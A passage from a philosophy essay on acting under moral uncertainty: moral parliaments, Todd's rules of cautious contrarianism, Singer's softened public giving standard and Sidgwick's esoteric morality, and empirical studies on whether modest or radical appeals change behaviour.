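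Nick Bostrom suggested a similar idea, the moral parliament, in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. You imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and you do what they decide. Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should bargain as if each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives a large party a reason to make concessions even to a small one. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so you never end up acting by chance on a view with hardly any support.

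In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner and would enjoy a pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She has a credence of 0.4 that only human welfare matters, 0.3 that pigs matter but clams don't, 0.1 that all animals matter, and 0.2 that eating pork is always forbidden. If she follows her favourite theory, she orders the pie. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, with a probability of 0.5. They think her parliament would probably choose the curry, which only 30% of the delegates consider permissible but no delegate strongly opposes.

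The parliament's verdict can depend on how many decisions it considers at once. In a case from Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on homeless people or on reducing the risk of extinction. One of her moral theories gives much more weight to reducing extinction risk, and the other to not killing. If the parliament considers both decisions together, each theory's delegates can concede the decision that matters less to them, so Jenny refuses to kill and funds work on extinction. If it considers them separately, the delegates have nothing to trade. Newberry and Ord accept that taking decisions one at a time can lead to a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. Considering all of life's decisions together would avoid this, but nobody could do that.

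A moral parliament doesn't always produce a moderate result either. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users choose their credences and a method for reaching a decision. In an example about animals, Rethink Priorities found that shrimp won when the delegates had to choose a single recipient by ranked-choice voting or by a Borda count, which awards points for each place in a delegate's ranking. The result depends on disputed assumptions about sentience and how much welfare each animal can have.

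### Todd's rules

Most people won't use a moral parliament to decide whether to give to charity. In his 80,000 Hours essay on moderation, written in 2023 after the collapse of FTX, Benjamin Todd offers seven simpler rules for what he calls "cautious contrarianism". The second column of the table gives the main danger each rule guards against.

| Rule | Danger |
|---|---|
| Start from conventional wisdom | Losing knowledge that customs contain but nobody can explain |
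| Make only a couple of careful bets against it, and explain what others have missed | Being wrong about many things at once, and paying the price of being unconventional in all of them |
| Examine each bet from several perspectives and look for the best objections | Deceiving yourself, or relying on a theory that leaves out something important |
| Avoid anything that looks very bad from one important perspective | Destroying something your favourite theory doesn't value |
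| Don't do what common sense considers very wrong "for the greater good" | Violating rights, and becoming someone who does so habitually |
| Among the remaining options, look for the one with the most upside | Being so cautious that you achieve very little |
| Be more careful the more power you have over others | Making a mistake that harms a great many people |

The last rule also helps with what Todd calls the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten groups could each take the same harmful action, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If every group acts on its own judgment and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. Checking with the other groups first makes this much less likely.

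Like Chappell, Todd thinks it is more important to moderate actions than beliefs. He considers it a warning sign when someone rapidly and radically changes their whole life because of a single argument, but he has no such worry about taking strange ideas seriously. A view with an 80% chance of being wrong can still be worth acting on when doing so would do a lot of good if the view is right and little harm if it is wrong.

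His rules do not require the shrimp donor to split her money. She may act on one perspective if the others are neutral, and Todd thinks the worst result of helping shrimp is probably wasted money. But someone who accepts Singer's argument wouldn't be neutral, because that money could have gone towards saving a child. Whether the donor may give everything to shrimp therefore depends on whether failing to help counts as "very bad" under the fourth rule. If it does, the rule may also forbid giving everything to the health charity, since on the shrimp view that would abandon a vast number of suffering animals.

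## Should one defend a softer version in public than one believes?

A donor who accepts Singer's conclusion might still ask her colleagues to give only a tenth of their income, because she thinks more of them will listen. She can honestly say that people should give at least a tenth, but she can't honestly say that a tenth is all anyone owes, because she thinks that is false.

### Singer's public standard

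Singer asks for less than he thinks people ought to give. In *The Life You Can Save* (2022), he restates his demanding argument but proposes "a much easier target" of roughly 5% of income for financially comfortable people. His suggested rates for American taxpayers start at 1% for incomes between $40,000 and $81,000 and rise to 50% for incomes above $53 million. He calculates that if everyone in the upper half of American taxpayers gave at these rates, they would raise $618 billion a year.

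Singer admits that this falls far short of his argument, since most people who have given 5% could give more without losing anything nearly as important as a life. He explains the gap by distinguishing what he ought to do as an individual from the moral code he should advocate. A code does good only if people follow it, and we evolved to care more about people we know than about distant strangers. If he urged everyone to give until they were nearly poor, few would do it. So he thinks he should advocate whatever level of giving will raise the most money. In his own case, human nature may explain why he keeps some of his spare cash, but he denies that it justifies keeping it.

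Singer treats praise and blame in the same way, as means of influencing behaviour. Bill and Melinda Gates had given away $50 billion while living in a house worth an estimated $127 million. Singer thinks that they could give more, but that we should praise them because they have done far more than most rich people.

Much of this is honest, because Singer presents the demanding argument and the easier target in the same book and explains why they differ. But he also describes people who give 5% as "fulfilling their obligations". By his own argument they are not, unless people are obligated to do only what it is useful to blame them for not doing. Someone who sees the table of rates without the explanation will probably conclude that 5% is enough, which contradicts Singer's view rather than being a weaker version of it.

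The economist Bryan Caplan accuses Singer of telling a noble lie. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, he suspects that Singer asks for so little because stating what utilitarianism really requires would put listeners off. Joe Walker asked Singer about this in a podcast interview, *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets* (2023). In the excerpt reprinted in Caplan's *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer agrees that publicly recommending that people give 10% would be "esoteric morality", or moral teaching meant for only some people, if asking for less would raise more money. He adds that he hasn't endorsed the 10% figure in recent years, and that if someone asked why they shouldn't give 20% or 40%, he would admit that the guideline was designed for general acceptance and tell them to give more. He was also relying on Walker not to put this exchange at the start of the programme.

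### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

The idea of esoteric morality comes from the English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Breaking a useful rule may do some good if it stays secret, but more harm than good if it becomes known, because the news would weaken the rule. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) concludes that in such cases it may be right to do, and to recommend privately, "what it would not be right to advocate openly". He adds that it may be right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others.

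Sidgwick thought that if everyone believed secrecy could make an act right, people would use this to excuse their wrongdoing, so utilitarians should keep that opinion fairly secret too. He published it anyway, and noted in a footnote that people commonly think it wrong to express in public speeches some disturbing opinions that may legitimately be published in books. Singer's request to Walker shows a similar caution.

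Sidgwick explains when secrecy matters by comparing celibacy with lying. Universal celibacy would be a disaster, but a person may permissibly choose it because plenty of others want to marry and will still want to after hearing that celibacy is permissible. But people's reluctance to lie depends on their believing that lying is wrong, so it would fade if everyone learned that they might lie whenever enough other people told the truth.

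He thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that approving a violation would do no harm. Secrecy protects wrongdoers from disapproval and damages the habit of telling the truth. He also noticed that professions and social groups have usually relaxed moral rules for themselves for their members' convenience, not for the good of the community.

The same reasoning can justify a public standard stricter than the private one. Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality*, ask whether it could apply to climate change. A consequentialist who thinks one person's emissions make no difference might still want everyone to believe they have a duty to reduce their own.

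### The Government House objection

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In Singer's account of the objection, colonial officials teach simple rules to the people they govern, whom they consider incapable of anything better, and quietly break those rules when they judge it best.

*Secrecy in consequentialism* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2010) defends Sidgwick. Singer told Walker that the colonial officials' belief in their own superiority is objectionable but not essential to esoteric morality. Anyone might find that an act would do good only if others didn't hear about it, without thinking them inferior.

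This answers the charge of colonial arrogance, but it is less successful against the complaint that some people are deciding which moral reasons others will hear. Singer's case still differs from Government House in an important way, because the officials there exempt themselves from rules that everyone else must follow, while Singer privately believes he must do more than he publicly asks of others. He gains nothing by the difference, except perhaps a larger audience. If his public standard wrongs anyone, it wrongs readers who would have given more had he been franker, and the people their money would have helped.

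De Lazari-Radek and Singer also use esoteric morality to defend consequentialism against our disapproval of some of its implications. Sidgwick said it might be best for someone to do an act and for others to blame them for it. Our disapproval of a secret killing that saves more lives might likewise be useful even if the killing is right. But, as with Eggleston's practical equilibrium, the usefulness of an intuition doesn't show whether it is true.

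Other philosophers reject secrecy on principle. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, defends requiring moral rules to be suitable for everyone to know and teach, so that people can use them to justify their behaviour to others. Cholbi (2020), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, argues that a theory that must be hidden from some people cannot justify the burdens it places on them. Each person knows best what a burden is like for them, so the theory needs their scrutiny. Cholbi's argument is strongest when the hidden theory would harm the people who don't know about it. It is weaker against a public standard that asks too little of donors, but someone in extreme poverty could still object that nobody consulted them about setting it at 5%.

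### Does asking for less achieve more?

Singer acknowledges that his defence depends on the factual assumption that a modest standard raises more money than a demanding one. In a passage from *One World* (2002), reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he had also considered the danger that people who hear they are doing wrong unless they make real sacrifices might come to take other moral rules less seriously too.

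Researchers have studied a similar question by comparing appeals to eat less meat with appeals to give it up. According to *Shifting norms, static behaviour* (2024), an early trial by Bobbie Macdonald and colleagues found that both appeals reduced the amount of meat people said they ate five weeks later, with no significant difference between them. In a 2020 study by Jo Anderson, 59.4% of participants were willing to pledge to eat less meat and only 15.4% to become vegetarian. But when participants received a restaurant voucher, those who had seen a video about cutting down were no more or less likely to order a meatless meal than those who had seen one about giving meat up.

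In *Cut back or give it up?* (2021), Sparkman, Macdonald and colleagues had Americans read a short opinion article and asked about their diets over the next five months. The analysis covered 1,650 people, according to Faunalytics' *Meeting Meat Eaters Halfway*. Readers of an article encouraging people to eat less meat reported eating 7–9% less. Readers of an article encouraging people to eliminate meat reported eating 2–4% less, which may have been due to chance. In a second experiment, with a nationally representative sample, neither article reduced consumption overall. Both seemed to affect liberals and people with more education, but the researchers found this only after dividing the sample into groups.

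"Eat less" could mean anything from one meal fewer to almost none. Cameron, Wilks and Jaeger (2023), in *Reduce by How Much?*, therefore asked 705 meat eaters whether they would reduce their consumption for a week by 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The researchers then worked out how many meals containing meat each request would save if everyone did what they said. These are some of the results for the 500 participants in the United States, Britain and Australia:

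| Requested reduction | Share who agreed | Meat meals saved per participant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 58% | 2.36 |
| 100% | 26% | 1.96 |

Asking for half worked best in this group. Among the remaining participants, all Dutch students, asking for 70% worked best, saving 3.12 meals compared with 2.40 for asking them to give up meat completely. The advantage over asking for 100% was small, at 0.12 standard deviations in the larger group and 0.18 among the students. It was not statistically significant in the United States, Britain or Australia taken separately.

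The method may also make large requests look worse than they are. Cameron and colleagues assumed that anyone who refused a request would change nothing, but a person who refuses to give up meat might still eat less of it after hearing the case for vegetarianism. They point out that the method could also favor large requests, because they asked each person for steadily larger reductions, and people who had just agreed to 50% may have found it easier to agree to 60%.

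Good intentions are also a poor guide to what people eat. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 randomised studies, with about 87,000 participants, that measured consumption at least a day after the intervention began. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, or about 0.3 meals a week for people whose diets vary as much as those in the larger group above. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the estimate to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Appeals to animal welfare had an average effect of 0.03 before that correction.

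These averages do not show whether asking people to cut down on meat works better than asking them to give it up. An earlier review by Maya Mathur and colleagues found that forceful messages such as "go vegan" did better than modest ones. The evidence gives some support to asking for a moderate change, but the choice may matter little if neither kind of message has much effect on what people eat.

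There is less evidence about giving. In an experiment published in 2009, Jen Shang and Rachel Croson had an American public radio station tell some callers how much another member had given. Mentioning a gift of $300, which was larger than most, raised the average donation by 12%, or about $13. Singer cites their research as a sign that high standards can help, but only within limits. The experiment shows that mentioning a large gift can make people slightly more generous, but it did not compare asking people for 5% of their income with asking for half of it.

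Singer didn't soften his message about meat. In *Animal Liberation* he called for a boycott, and when Walker asked why he had not been equally demanding about poverty, he replied that giving has no natural stopping point, since nothing makes 10% a better figure than 11%. He also said he hadn't found it very hard to give up meat. These are reasonable differences, but they don't show that a modest request works better for giving. On the present evidence, someone who asks for less because they expect it to achieve more is largely guessing.

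### When others are more radical

People who state a radical view openly may also change how the public sees moderates on the same side, either by making them look reasonable in comparison or by making the whole cause look foolish. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change, they kept the description of a moderate group constant and varied what participants read about a second group in the same movement.

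Participants supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates then seemed less radical, and participants identified with them more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that a philosopher who openly says that insects matter more in total than humans will win support for modest reforms, but they also do not show that saying so would hurt those reforms.

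Outside the laboratory, Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in Britain before and after the campaign group Just Stop Oil disrupted a London motorway in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. This study also concerns disruptive tactics, and it measured support for an organisation, not changes in people's own behaviour.

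### What softening hides

Even if softening a message makes it more effective, it can mislead readers. Someone who trusts an author to say what they believe may take a modest recommendation for the author's whole view. If Singer's only public statement were "give 5%", a reader might reasonably think that Singer had considered the question carefully and decided 5% was enough. The statement would be true if it meant "at least 5%", but it would still mislead that reader.

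Softening can also protect a radical thesis from criticism. If its supporters discuss it only among themselves, they are less likely to hear the best objections from people who don't share their outlook. This is especially dangerous when they act on the thesis. A reader who commented on Caplan's post pointed out that clever people can persuade themselves that they are serving the common good when they are serving themselves, and gave Sam Bankman-Fried as an example. When Walker asked Singer for a noble lie that had worked, Singer couldn't think of one offhand, and mentioned the Iraq War as a case that had gone badly wrong. This isn't strong evidence that noble lies always fail, because successful ones might stay hidden, as Walker had suggested. But anyone who proposes a new one has little experience to learn from.

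Another way to avoid criticism is to switch between a strong claim and a mild one. In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this pattern after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. People wanted to live in the bailey, which was pleasant but hard to defend, and when attacked they retreated to the motte, a mound with a tower. Suppose a campaigner writes that insects' interests outweigh ours. When a critic objects, she says she meant only that insects deserve some consideration, which hardly anyone in the audience wants to deny. Once the critic has gone, she repeats the original claim without having defended it.

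Having a strong and a mild version of a thesis doesn't by itself make someone guilty of this. Singer said openly that he believed the stronger of his two principles, so a critic who refutes it has refuted something he defends. The campaigner could do the same by saying that she believes the strong claim but that her proposal needs only the mild one. She would then have to answer the critic's objections to the strong claim or admit that she has no answer.

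An author who believes a strong claim but consistently publishes only a mild one doesn't expose the strong claim to attack, as the campaigner at least sometimes does. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that Sebo holds back in *The Moral Circle* partly because he doesn't trust readers to follow him the whole way. They concede that a soft approach might sometimes be the best way to reduce a great wrong, but call it "less than completely frank". They would like him to describe what the world might look like if humans lived mainly to serve other beings. If he is unsure whether to save a stranger or ten million ants, they want him to say so and explain what the answer depends on, which would give readers "a clearer target to criticize or build constructively upon".

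The criticism of what Sebo leaves unsaid is fair, but it shouldn't rest on a guess about his motives. He may write mildly because he is uncertain, and he has defended far more radical conclusions in an article that anyone can read. Being frank also doesn't require an author to open with their most alarming belief or repeat it whenever they propose a reform. A campaigner for better treatment of farmed shrimp can leave out her views on how much insects matter in total, provided she doesn't deny them when asked and her proposal doesn't depend on them.

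A person can also set a modest standard for others without hiding a higher one. Singer describes Paul Farmer, a doctor who co-founded the charity Partners in Health to treat poor patients. Farmer took no holidays but encouraged his colleagues to take them. He wouldn't spend money on luxuries, but he didn't criticize people who did, as long as they also gave something to the poor. Anyone who knew how Farmer lived could tell that he believed in giving more than that.
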